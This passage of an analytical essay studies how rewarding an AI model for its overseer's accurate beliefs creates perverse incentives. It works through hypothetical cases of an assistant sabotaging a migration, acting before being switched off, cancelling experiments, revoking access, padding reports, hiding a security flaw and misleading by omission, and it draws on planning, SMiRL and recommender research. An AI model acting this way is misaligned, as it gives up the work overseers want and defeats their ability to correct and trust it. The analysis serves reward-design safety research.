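expected loss = p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²

= b² + p[(1 − b)² − b²]

= b² + p(1 − 2b)

This is a straight line in p with slope 1 − 2b, so unless the slope is zero, the loss is lowest at one end. If the overseer leans toward expecting the event (b above 0.5), the slope is negative and the assistant does best by making the event certain, whereas if she leans the other way, it does best by making the event impossible. If her credence is exactly 0.5, the loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the chance.

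In the migration example the expected loss is 0.64 − 0.6p:

| Chance of failure | Belief gap | Event's own uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Above 0.8, the belief gap widens again, but the event's own uncertainty shrinks faster, so the total still falls. The assistant therefore pushes the probability of failure past her belief until failure is certain, which leaves her slightly underconfident that it will happen.

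The Brier loss is proper, but that doesn't help here, because propriety only means that the best credence for a fixed chance is the chance itself. If the credence is fixed and the AI can change the chance, the loss gives it no reason to stop where the two match.

To steer, the assistant therefore only has to know whether the overseer's credence is above or below one half, which is easier than estimating her exact credence. It can also steer in small steps, because the expected loss falls in proportion to the change in probability. If skipping a check raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss falls by 0.06, exactly as much as when the chance rises from 0.9 to 1. An overseer is much less likely to notice a skipped check than a deleted database.

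### What sabotage pays in the migration example

Steering costs the assistant some task reward when the overseer wants the migration to work. Suppose that success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth 0, that the assistant's task reward equals her payoff, and that even careful work cannot bring the chance of failure below 0.1. The assistant has four main options:

| What the assistant does | Her credence in failure | Chance of failure | Expected task reward | Expected loss | Expected total reward |
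|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally, and she hears nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9 − 0.58λ |
| Works normally and informs her fully | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 − 0.09λ |
| Sabotages the migration silently | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04λ |
| Sabotages it and tells her it will fail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the overseer believes what the assistant shows her, informing her earns more reward than saying nothing for any positive λ, as the designer intended. Announced sabotage makes her beliefs more accurate still, removing the last 0.09 of loss, but it gives up 0.9 of task reward. It therefore earns more than informing her only when λ exceeds 10, meaning that the penalty for one completely wrong belief is larger than the reward for ten successful migrations. The assistant could announce the sabotage without confessing to it by saying "This migration is going to fail." That would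 be true, and she half expects it anyway, though the assistant would have to say it too late for her to step in.

Suppose she will not listen, perhaps because earlier reports were too optimistic and she has learned to ignore them. The assistant then scores 0.9 − 0.58λ if it works normally and −0.04λ if it sabotages the migration. Sabotage cuts the loss by 0.54, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 0.9/0.54, or about 1.67.

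A designer could easily choose a λ above 1.67. Raising λ strengthens both the incentive to inform the overseer and the incentive to make the overseer's expectations come true. In the example of the two computing machines, the accuracy reward prevented the assistant from showing a false display only if λ was above 4.5. If one assistant did both jobs, with payoffs in the same units, a λ high enough to prevent that deception would also give the assistant a higher total payoff for wrecking a migration when the overseer ignores its reports.

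### When steering pays

If the assistant cannot change the overseer's beliefs, success is worth v to her, and she has a credence b above one half in failure, then making failure more likely raises the assistant's expected reward whenever λ is greater than v/(2b − 1). With v equal to 1, this threshold is 5 at a credence of 0.6, about 1.67 at 0.8, and about 1.11 at 0.95. The threshold does not depend on the original chance of failure, so it is the same for a reliable system as for an unreliable one.

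Pessimistic expectations are the dangerous ones here. If the overseer's credence in failure were 0.2, the expected loss would be 0.04 + 0.6p, where p is the probability of failure. The assistant would then improve its accuracy reward by making the migration more reliable, which the task reward also favours. But optimism is safe only if the scored proposition is about what she cares about. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.1 to "tonight's security scan will report a problem". The assistant can make her belief more accurate by fixing the problems or by narrowing the scan so that it misses them.

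The value of λ above which silent sabotage beats normal work depends heavily on how much the overseer updates on the assistant's evidence. If the evidence lowers her credence in failure only from 0.8 to 0.6, normal work leaves a loss of 0.34 and the threshold is 3. The threshold is about 1.67 if she ignores the evidence and much higher if she accepts it.

Communication can also fail because it takes too much of the overseer's time. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that a software deployment will take more than an hour, when it would take twenty minutes. Interrupting her to say so wastes 0.1 of her time, and dragging the job out wastes only 0.02. If the assistant finishes early and says nothing, the accuracy loss is 0.64. If it dawdles, the accuracy loss is 0.04. For any λ between about 0.03 and 2, the assistant does best to dawdle. With a larger λ it tells her, and with a smaller one it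 just finishes the job. The harm here is small, but an assistant makes many decisions of about this size, and steering is worthwhile in them at values of λ far too low to make sabotage worthwhile.

Limiting the assistant's influence over events also helps, but it protects some overseers more than others. If the assistant can raise the chance of failure to 0.9 at most, announced sabotage never benefits it, because an event with a chance of 0.9 is exactly as uncertain as one with a chance of 0.1. At a maximum of 0.95, announced sabotage benefits the assistant only when λ exceeds 20. If the overseer won't listen, each small increase in the chance of failure benefits the assistant at the same λ as total sabotage, so limiting its influence limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive.

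### Robots that act as people expect

Robotics researchers have built planners that make the choice between conforming and explaining deliberately. In explicable planning, a robot gives up some efficiency in order to act as people expect. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the robot choose the plan that minimises

cost of the plan + α · distance from the plan the human expects

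This objective has the same form as the accuracy reward, with a task term, a term for the gap between behaviour and expectation, and a weight α in place of λ. The motivation is sensible. A robot that has trouble moving around might find it easiest to darken a room by breaking the light bulbs, while the people in the room expect it to use the switch or the blinds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a robot that built towers from blocks on a table. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones. In one problem, the least-effort plan left the heavy block where it was and stacked the two light blocks on top of it, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block too. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems, marked which actions made sense to them as part of building a tower, and rated each plan from 1 to 10.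 They could make sense of 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort plans, and gave them average ratings of 9.65 and 6.92. The researchers had picked problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use.

The explicable plan did not show the viewers that one block was heavy. The robot earned its higher ratings by doing extra work to match their assumption without correcting it.

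The robot can instead explain its plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of changes to the human's picture of the task, chosen so that the robot's plan becomes the best plan in the revised picture. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), model reconciliation is still a recurring theme in research on explaining plans, and user studies suggest that people understand such explanations and find them natural.

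*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) combines conforming and explaining in one planner, which minimises the number of facts it has to explain plus a weight times the extra cost of the plan. In the paper's demonstration, a commander outside a collapsed building has a map from before the disaster and asks a rescue robot for a photograph. The route she expects no longer exists. The robot can take a new route through fallen walls, which means telling her three facts about the building, or tell her one fact and clear the rubble from a corridor that her map still shows as open. When the weight on plan cost is low, it clears the rubble, which makes her map right about that corridor. This is literally steering, and it may well be the right decision when the radio link is poor.

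Twenty-seven people then played the commander in a game based on this scenario. They saw routes on an out-of-date map, judged whether each was the best one, and could buy an explanation for a few points. The three kinds of plan compared as follows:

| Plan | Facts to explain (average) | Cost of the plan (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the human expects | none | 16 |

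The plan people expected had nearly three times the cost of the robot's best plan. On these averages, the planner would conform fully when the weight on plan cost was below about 0.13, compromise when it was between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain everything when it was above 0.5. The players asked for fewer explanations when the robot did what they expected, but they still asked about a third of the time, which Chakraborti and colleagues attribute partly to a scoring system that made players cautious. The figures for the compromise and expected plans are rough because they come from only 25 and 40 cases.

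These planners consider only plans that achieve the goal, a safeguard that the accuracy reward lacks. The "expected plan" is also the best plan as the human understands the task, so it assumes a competent robot. A robot that conforms to it may waste effort, but it still takes the photograph. An accuracy reward scores whatever the overseer predicts, and she can predict that the job will fail or that the assistant will misbehave.

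### When she expects the assistant to overstep

A designer might try to prevent silent sabotage by also scoring the overseer's beliefs about the assistant. Suppose the list includes "the assistant will follow its instructions tonight". If her credence in this is 0.95, silent sabotage adds a loss of 0.90. The total loss from sabotage is then about 0.94, against 0.58 for normal work that she hears nothing about, so the assistant gains nothing from sabotage at any λ.

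If she distrusts the assistant, the added proposition has the opposite effect, because the assistant can make her beliefs more accurate by confirming her distrust. If her credence that it will follow its instructions is 0.2, the total loss is 0.58 + 0.64 = 1.22 after normal work and 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 after sabotage. The threshold for sabotage therefore falls from about 1.67 to about 0.79.

The assistant would also struggle to talk her out of this belief. It can show her test results for the migration, but it can mostly offer only assurances about its own conduct, and an assistant that planned to overstep would offer the same ones. It could give up the permissions it would need to overstep and let her check that they are gone, but some jobs require those permissions.

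Suppose the overseer presses the off switch whenever she thinks the assistant is more likely than not to overstep. At a credence of 0.8 she will press it. The loss is 0.64 if she stops the assistant before it oversteps, and 0.04 if it oversteps first. On accuracy alone, then, the assistant has a reason to act before she can stop it, and it has this reason exactly when she is about to do so. At a credence of 0.3 she would leave it running, and the accuracy reward would favour obedience, since the loss would be 0.09 if the assistant obeyed and 0.49 if it overstepped.

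*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) models a supervisor of this kind over many rounds. The less she trusts the robot, the more often she watches it, and she can stop it if she sees something unexpected. The robot can follow the plan she expects, follow its own more efficient plan, or compromise between the two. In this model, it behaves as she expects and gives explanations in the early rounds, then moves to its more efficient plans once she trusts it.

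Looking ahead can also help an assistant with an accuracy reward, because expectations change with experience. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gives the example of someone who sees a robot fly for the first time and then expects it to fly whenever it needs to. Suppose the overseer watches the assistant but leaves it running. Each night of obedience is worth 1 and lowers her credence that it will overstep by 0.2, from 0.8 down to 0. Each night of overstepping is worth 0 and raises her credence by 0.1 until it reaches 1. With λ at 5, obeying for one night earns 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 and overstepping earns −0.2, so an assistant that considers only tonight oversteps. Over seven nights, obedience earns 7 − 6 = 1 in total and overstepping earns −0.25. An assistant that considers all seven nights therefore obeys, but only if she leaves it running while she still expects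 it to overstep, which a careful overseer would not do.

Building trust also weakens oversight. Zahedi and colleagues present it as an advantage that a trusted robot can stop explaining itself and pursue the team's goal with little risk that the supervisor will intervene. They assume that the robot's model of the task is correct. If the model is wrong, the trust the robot has built leads the supervisor to stop monitoring it just when she needs to catch the mistake.

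### When making a belief true is welcome

The obvious objection is that people often want others to make their beliefs true. If an overseer wrongly believes that the server-room door is locked, she would probably rather have the assistant lock it than tell her that she forgot. Keeping a promise also means making someone's expectation come true. And an assistant that ignores what people take for granted can do harm. In an example from *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), one person secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and another still expects to have it after dinner. If the second person's credence that the cake would be there was 0.95, an accuracy reward would reduce an assistant's reward by 0.90λ for taking it.

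The door differs from the migration because she wants the door locked. If λ is set to zero, the task reward still leads the assistant to lock the door, because a locked door is worth something to her. But the assistant no longer has any reason to sabotage the migration, since its only motive for doing so was the accuracy reward.

The assistant could also make her belief more accurate by changing it, but suppose it can't reach her tonight. She gives a credence of 0.1 to the door being locked, and a locked door is worth 1 to her. A helpful assistant locks it even though she expects it to be open. With an accuracy reward based on squared error, locking the door brings a loss of 0.81 and leaving it open brings a loss of 0.01, so the assistant leaves it open if λ, the weight on accuracy, is above 1.25.

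The overseer's beliefs can help fill gaps in an incomplete task reward. People tend to arrange things the way they like them, so her belief that the door is locked is some evidence that she wants it locked. She may also have left a laptop in the room because she thinks the door is locked, which makes a locked door more important to her. These are reasons to treat her beliefs as evidence about her interests, which an assistant in an assistance game already does. They don't justify rewarding a match between her beliefs and the world, because she may expect a migration to fail without wanting it to.

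Sharadin draws a similar line in medicine. He imagines a doctor whose software has predicted that a patient will prefer radiation to surgery. When she says that she prefers surgery, the doctor offers her gruesome pictures of surgical accidents, because her answer lowers the software's accuracy score. Doctors may sometimes try to change a patient's mind for her own good, and a prediction may influence her without anyone intending it, but Sharadin rules out changing her preferences as a means to a better score. By the same standard, an assistant may lock the door to keep the room secure, but shouldn't do so to keep the overseer's beliefs accurate. The overseer can't tell which motive the assistant had by finding the door locked, because the two motives lead to different actions only when what she expects differs from what she wants.

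Even if the overseer would welcome the assistant locking the door, she won't learn that she forgot to lock it unless the assistant tells her. She will then be just as confident on a night when the assistant is switched off. If she left the door unlocked that night, her credence of 0.95 that it was locked would give her a loss of 0.90. Telling her the next morning would help her, but it would not increase the assistant's reward for the belief it has already made true.

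## Making the world easier to be right about

Suppose the overseer believes whatever the assistant shows her, and the assistant tells her everything it knows. Then b = p, and only the event's own uncertainty, p(1 − p), is left. The assistant can still reduce that by simplifying, that is, by making the event more certain, so perfect honesty does not remove the incentive to simplify.

An assistant that steers pushes events toward what the overseer already believes, so it makes failure certain if she leans toward expecting failure. An assistant that simplifies can push either way, because a fully informed overseer changes her belief as the chance changes. Certain failure and certain success both bring the loss to zero, and the task reward determines which one the assistant prefers. The assistant also gains much more by settling an event than by making it slightly less uncertain. Raising a chance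 from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the loss by only 0.01, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by 0.09.

### Ten experiments

Suppose the overseer runs a research group that has planned ten independent experiments, and the assistant controls the laboratory's schedule. She knows that each experiment has a 50% chance of success, and each is worth 1 to her if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scored propositions include "experiment 1 will succeed" and so on up to 10, and a cancelled experiment counts as not succeeding.

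Each experiment carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ten together carry 2.5. The assistant could run them, cancel them and tell her so, or replace each with a repeat of an old experiment that always works and is worth only 0.1 to her:

| What the assistant does | Expected task reward | Expected loss | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all ten | 5 | 2.5 | 5 − 2.5λ |
| Cancels all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
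| Replaces all ten with safe repeats | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cancelling an experiment beats running it when λ exceeds 2. Because the experiments are independent, the same threshold applies to each one, and the assistant has no reason to stop after cancelling five. If safe repeats are available, the threshold drops to 1.6, and above it the assistant replaces the real experiments with repeats whose results everybody already knows.

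More generally, an experiment with a chance p of success and a value v adds vp to the task reward and subtracts λp(1 − p) through the accuracy penalty, so cancelling it increases the total reward when λ is greater than v/(1 − p). With v equal to 1, the threshold is 10 for an experiment that works nine times in ten, 2 for one that works half the time and about 1.11 for one that works one time in ten. As λ rises, the AI cancels the experiments least likely to work first, unless their value is high enough to make up for the odds. The accuracy penalty doesn't depend on v, so an experiment with an even chance of success carries a penalty of 0.25λ however much is at stake.

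The reward can also discourage the assistant from improving a long shot. If it can't cancel an experiment with a 0.1 chance of success but can raise that chance to 0.3, doing so increases the task reward by 0.2 and the loss from 0.09 to 0.21. For any λ above about 1.67, it gets more reward by leaving the experiment alone.

### Fewer options, fewer free choices, less novelty

The same incentive applies to anything that makes events hard to predict, including other people's decisions. Suppose a customer is equally likely to choose any of n products, and the list has one proposition for each. The total expected loss is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten products, 0.5 for two and zero for one. An assistant that manages the catalogue can therefore make the overseer more accurate about this customer by offering fewer products.

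Suppose twenty engineers can change the settings on the company's servers, and each has a 0.3 chance of doing so on a given night. The overseer knows this, and her expected loss is 20 × 0.21 = 4.2. If the assistant revokes their access and tells her, her loss is zero. Similarly, her expected loss is 0.21 for a new version of some software with a 0.3 chance of failing, but about 0.02 for an old version with a 0.02 chance. The accuracy reward therefore favours keeping the old version, however much better the new one would be when it works.

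In each case the overseer knows exactly what is going on. Unlike with undiscovered sabotage, she can object, but only if the assistant tells her before it acts and she can overrule it.

### The dark room

Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about a similar incentive since at least 2012, when discussing theories that say minds minimise surprise. According to predictive processing, the mind's core aim is to reduce the error in its predictions about what it will experience. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to living things, which on his account keep down a quantity that sets an upper limit on their long-run surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle of why people do not find a dark, silent room and stay there, even though such a room offers almost no surprises.

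The creature predicts its own experience, whereas an accuracy reward scores the overseer's beliefs and gives the reward to the AI. But a fully informed overseer's beliefs keep up with events, just as the creature's predictions do. In both cases, the only remaining error comes from events that are inherently uncertain.

One reply is that the room would not stay predictable. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* argues that what matters is average error over the long run, and that hunger, worried relatives and the landlord would eventually disturb anyone who stayed. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) answer with the philosopher Colin Klein's observation that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the person dies. The same applies to the laboratory. If cancelling the experiments will bankrupt the company in two years,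 an overseer who knows this has an accurate belief about the bankruptcy, so the accuracy reward does not penalize it.

Friston replies that dark rooms are surprising to creatures like us. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes H[S], the average surprise of a creature's states as such, from H[S|m], their average surprise given the creature's model m of itself and the world. The model includes inborn expectations, such as not being short of water. Being in a dark room violates these expectations, and a person can satisfy them by leaving. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark describe such expectations as optimistic predictions that persist even through a famine and drive the body to look for food.

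Sun and Firestone worry that this makes the theory trivial, since "we predicted that we would" can explain any behaviour. In a later reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, they imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that satisfy every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay there either. If the defender adds expectations about friends and hikes, they say, those count as optimistic only because the person wants friends and hikes. The theory then depends on separate desires, which it was supposed to do without.

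This reply gives a designer little help, whatever its merits as psychology. It relies on some predictions not changing in response to evidence. If the overseer kept expecting the experiments to go ahead regardless of the evidence, the accuracy reward would discourage cancelling them, because cancelling would make her wrong. But the assistant is supposed to inform her, and once she accepts that the experiments are cancelled, her belief no longer protects them. A designer can instead give the assistant a desire for successful experiments, but that is the task reward, which the assistant already has and which an accuracy term with λ above 2 outweighs.

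Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different reply in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that leaving the dark room reduces surprise later. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long enough future gets credit for actions that teach it something, so it explores. Sun and Firestone ask how long is long enough, and point out that a terminally ill patient, who has little future left, may still take the trip she always wanted.

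This reply partly carries over. Suppose an experiment would show whether some fact holds, and the list includes both the experiment's result and the fact itself, which is scored after the experiment would have taken place. If the experiment runs, the assistant loses 0.25 on the result and nothing on the fact, because the overseer knows the fact by then. If the assistant cancels it, the loss is the same but falls on the fact instead of the result. If two further propositions on the list depend on the same fact, and events will settle all three anyway, the assistant loses 0.25 by running the experiment and 0.75 by cancelling it, so the accuracy reward now favours running it. But often nobody will find out about the fact without the experiment. Cancelling then leaves the designer with no outcome to score the fact against, and the credit for learning disappears. There is also no credit for learning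 if the assistant's reward covers only tonight's events.

Some versions of the free-energy account also include an explicit bonus for variety. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes a quantity that adds the expected value of an agent's future states to their entropy, a measure of how varied they are, so the agent tries to keep its options open. The accuracy reward has no such bonus, and for the customer with ten products it favors less variety.

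The dark room is a practical problem for people who build agents on these principles. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that could learn to prefer whatever its world model predicts with certainty. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, it would stay in the part of its environment that it could predict best. The designers adjust a scaling parameter so that the agent instead picks actions that should improve its model.

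### Agents trained to minimise surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to do almost exactly what the dark room objection describes. Their method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, keeps a running model of the situations the agent has met so far in the current episode. The agent's reward for entering a situation s is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gives to s. A situation with probability 0.5 earns about −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 earns about −4.6, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its situations familiar. The predictions come from the agent's own model, and no human's beliefs enter the reward.

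The agents learned useful skills. In Tetris, an agent with no other reward learned near-perfect play, because clearing rows keeps the board much the same. In Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents trained to seek novelty did badly at the same tasks; the humanoid, for example, jumped off the cliff.

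In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape only through doors that moved between episodes. With an added bonus for exploration, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on to reach a quiet room that the enemies couldn't enter. This fits the argument of Seth and colleagues, although the agent explored in order to reach a dark room and stay there.

Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because things go wrong in them unless the agent acts, as when blocks pile up or robots fall over. Surprise and failure nearly coincide there, so an agent has to become skilful to avoid surprise. They say the method may trivially find a dull policy in a static environment, and they expected it to do poorly on most Atari games. A more important difference is that success in the ten experiments is exactly as surprising as failure, so avoiding surprise means giving up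 both.

The researchers also added the surprise reward to ordinary task rewards, as task + α · surprise reward, which has the same form as T plus a weighted accuracy term. Learning sped up and falls became rarer, as expected when the task is to avoid falling. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) tried the combination in a simulated energy-control problem and found that energy use became steadier.

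Another experiment comes closer to the case of a human's expectations. Berseth and colleagues started the model off with a user-specified picture of a Tetris board, such as a checkerboard, so that the predictions came from outside the agent. The same reward then led the agent to arrange its blocks to resemble the picture.

### Learners that change their own data

The surprise-minimising agents did what their designers intended. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) instead studies systems that were only supposed to predict well, and examines when they would learn to make their own task easier.

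The simplest test isolates the incentive to make the world simpler. A learner has to guess two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Suppose both start with a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. If the learner instead keeps guessing just over 0.5 for the first number, its average squared error from the second round on is about 1.25 for that number and zero for the other. The learner does better by making a slightly false prediction every round, because doing so makes the world easier to predict.

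Learners trained in the ordinary way, one round at a time, almost never used the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often used it. The scoring had not changed, but the selection step kept whichever learners had done well, including those that had done well because an earlier guess had made the world easier to predict.

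Krueger and colleagues remedied the problem in this test by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier predictions. The remedy did not work well in their more realistic simulation, a news site whose recommender predicts which type of article each visitor will click. Seeing a topic at the top of the page increases a visitor's interest in it, and visitors who dislike the top article come back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, its visitors' interests changed more, and the makeup of its audience changed faster. Typically only one type of visitor remained by the end, which partly explains why the recommender's predictions improved.

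These scores again measure the learner's own predictions. The effects studied also fall on later rounds, so short-sighted learners mostly ignored them. But an assistant that cancels an experiment changes the outcome its reward is about to score, so it would have the incentive even if it optimized only for the current round.

### Recommenders and predictable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a much broader claim about real recommenders. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, Russell argues that the algorithms that select social media content change users' preferences to make the users more predictable, because a site can offer predictable users items they are more likely to click. Russell argues that in practice this pushes users toward more extreme political views.

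The claim about incentives is sound if some users are easier to predict or satisfy than others and what the site shows can turn one kind into the other. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which both conditions hold. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove its simulated users' preferences toward a single point. A recommender that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. When the same users saw a random selection, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

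That simulation rewarded engagement, not the accuracy of anyone's predictions. Like the simulated news site, it assumed that content changes people, so it can show how a recommender would use that influence but not how much influence real recommenders have. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of undesirable shifts in practice.

It is difficult to measure how much a system changes its users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system's predictions improve, it may have learned about its users, the users may have changed on their own, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit it. Click records can also mislead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how a system that detects a slight preference for one item recommends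 it more often and so collects more data about it, even if the user's preferences never change. Someone reading those records might conclude that the user's tastes had narrowed when only the recommendations had.

A researcher could test Russell's claim directly by assigning some users to the recommender and others to a random feed, then checking whose later choices an independent model predicts better. Without such a comparison, it remains a conjecture that the incentive has this effect on real people. The claim that it pushes them toward political extremes needs separate evidence, because the easiest preferences to predict could be moderate ones.

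Even if confirmed, this would be evidence about a related problem. The recommender predicts the person, while an accuracy reward scores the person's own predictions about the world. The two problems overlap when she is predicting other people, such as the twenty engineers, or her own future choices.

### Reliable machines and clear interfaces

Much of civilisation consists of making things predictable. Berseth and colleagues mention that people protect themselves from surprise by building homes and cities with supplies of water and electricity. A designer could reasonably hope that an accuracy reward would push an assistant to make similar improvements.

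Some of the usual examples of simplifying count here as informing. A clear interface mostly helps a person know what a button will do, which moves her credence toward the chance without changing the chance. An interface simplifies only if it removes possible outcomes, for instance by dropping half the buttons.

Making a machine more reliable also makes it easier to predict. If the assistant reduces a server's chance of failing from 0.1 to 0.01, an informed overseer's expected loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. But, as with the locked door, the task reward alone would have led the assistant to do this, provided the repair was worth making. Krueger and colleagues draw a similar line by asking whether a change serves the system's purpose. Their example is a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the driver brakes and avoids the collision, the warning turns out to be false, but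 the device has served its purpose by changing the event it predicted.

This test assumes that the task reward captures the purpose. If that reward gives no value to the engineers' freedom to change the settings, an assistant with any positive λ has a reason to revoke their access and none to keep it. The uncertainty term can't make the distinction, because a disk with a 0.3 chance of failing and a colleague with a 0.3 chance of trying something new each add 0.21 to it.

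Carroll and colleagues suggest a different test for preferences: compare them with how they would have developed under a random recommender, and treat large departures as suspect. They accept that this will penalise some harmless systems. A similar test for servers, comparing their state with what would have happened anyway, would flag the useful repair as well as the revoked access.

The designer could also require the assistant to ask the overseer before cancelling the experiments. If she were fully informed, she would presumably say no. This works for large, visible decisions, but nobody would expect the assistant to ask about every small one. Suppose it has to choose between an established method that always yields 0.9 and a new one that yields 2 half the time and otherwise nothing. The new method is worth 1 on average but carries a loss of 0.25, so the assistant picks the established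 one whenever λ exceeds 0.4. A hundred such choices would reduce the overseer's expected value by 10, as much as she stood to gain from twenty of the original experiments.

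## Choosing which beliefs are counted

Suppose the designer removes every permission that lets the assistant affect events, so that it can only send the overseer messages. It can no longer cancel experiments or sabotage a migration, but it can still use selection, by influencing which propositions count toward its accuracy reward or how much each one counts.

The choice of propositions can change which forecaster looks more accurate, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson, 2019) describes two weather forecasters. Ankita is sure that one short storm will come this week, and puts 75% on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. Bojan puts 0% on every day. The storm comes on Thursday. If only the daily forecasts count, Ankita's total Brier loss is 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, so Bojan looks more accurate. If the list also includes "there will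 be a storm this week", Bojan's loss rises to 2 and Ankita's stays at 1.125.

### Padding the list

The accuracy reward defined earlier adds up the losses, but many measures of accuracy average them instead. Suppose the overseer has a credence of 0.7 in each of two falsehoods, "last night's backup is complete" and "no outsider can read the customer records". Each gives a loss of 0.49, so the average is 0.49. The assistant then sends her a report of 98 trivial truths about the office equipment, and she becomes certain of them all. The average falls to 0.98/100 = 0.0098, though her credences about the backup and the records have not changed.

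Padding also removes most of the assistant's reason to correct her. Telling her the truth about the backup would have reduced the average loss by 0.245 before the report, but reduces it by only 0.0049 afterwards. If the conversation lowers the task reward by 0.01, the assistant would have told her before the report for any λ above about 0.04, but now tells her only if λ is above about 2.

Adding up the losses stops this trick, since a belief with no loss adds nothing to the total. But then no belief on the list can raise the assistant's reward, so the assistant gains by shortening the list. If the designer instead gives a positive score for each belief, say 1 minus the loss, the assistant again gains by padding the list, because the two important beliefs score 1.02 together and the trivial ones score 98. A list that the assistant cannot change avoids both problems, but whoever writes it has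 to foresee every question that will matter.

### Easy questions, hard questions and trades

If nobody fixes the list of questions in advance, it might consist of whatever the overseer has recently considered. The assistant can then raise its score by drawing her attention to easy questions. Even an entirely true status report could do this if it dwelt on finished work, which she is rarely wrong about.

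The assistant can also keep hard questions from arising. Suppose it finds a flaw in the company's software and knows that there is a 0.3 chance that attackers will exploit it this month. The overseer has never thought about the flaw, so the question of whether it will be exploited is not on the list. If the assistant warns her, she forms the correct credence of 0.3, but the new proposition adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the expected loss and lowers the assistant's expected reward by 0.21λ. A designer could treat any question she has not considered as if she had a credence of 0.5 in it, for a loss of 0.25, and then warning her would increase the assistant's expected reward. But somebody other than the assistant would have to put the question on the list, and the assistant may be the only one who knows about the flaw.

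A trade makes the overseer less accurate about one thing and more accurate about others. Suppose ten sensors monitor the servers, and the assistant has checked that all ten readings are right. The overseer distrusts the sensors and has a credence of 0.5 in each reading, so her loss is 0.25 per reading and 2.5 in total. She would trust them if an engineer had inspected them this week, but she correctly believes that nobody has. If the assistant convinces her that an engineer did, her loss rises from 0 to 1 on the inspection and falls to 0 on the ten readings, which brings the total down to 1.

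If she trusted the assistant's report of the readings, the assistant would have no reason to tell the lie, since it could bring the loss to zero by reporting them accurately. A truthfulness rule would forbid the lie, but the assistant might get the same effect by telling her that an engineer was in the server room on Tuesday and leaving out that he came to fix the lights.

### The garden of epistemic imps

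Philosophers call an offer of this kind an epistemic bribe. The best-known example comes from Hilary Greaves. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will soon come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain the child is there, each comes out with probability 1/2, and if she is certain no child is there, all ten come out.

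Suppose that Emily knows this rule and sets her credence about each of the ten children to the true chance. As Konek and Levinstein calculate, her expected Brier loss over the eleven propositions is

(1 − x)² + 10 · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

| Credence that the child in view is there | Loss on that child | Expected loss on the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.475 | 2.485 |
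| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

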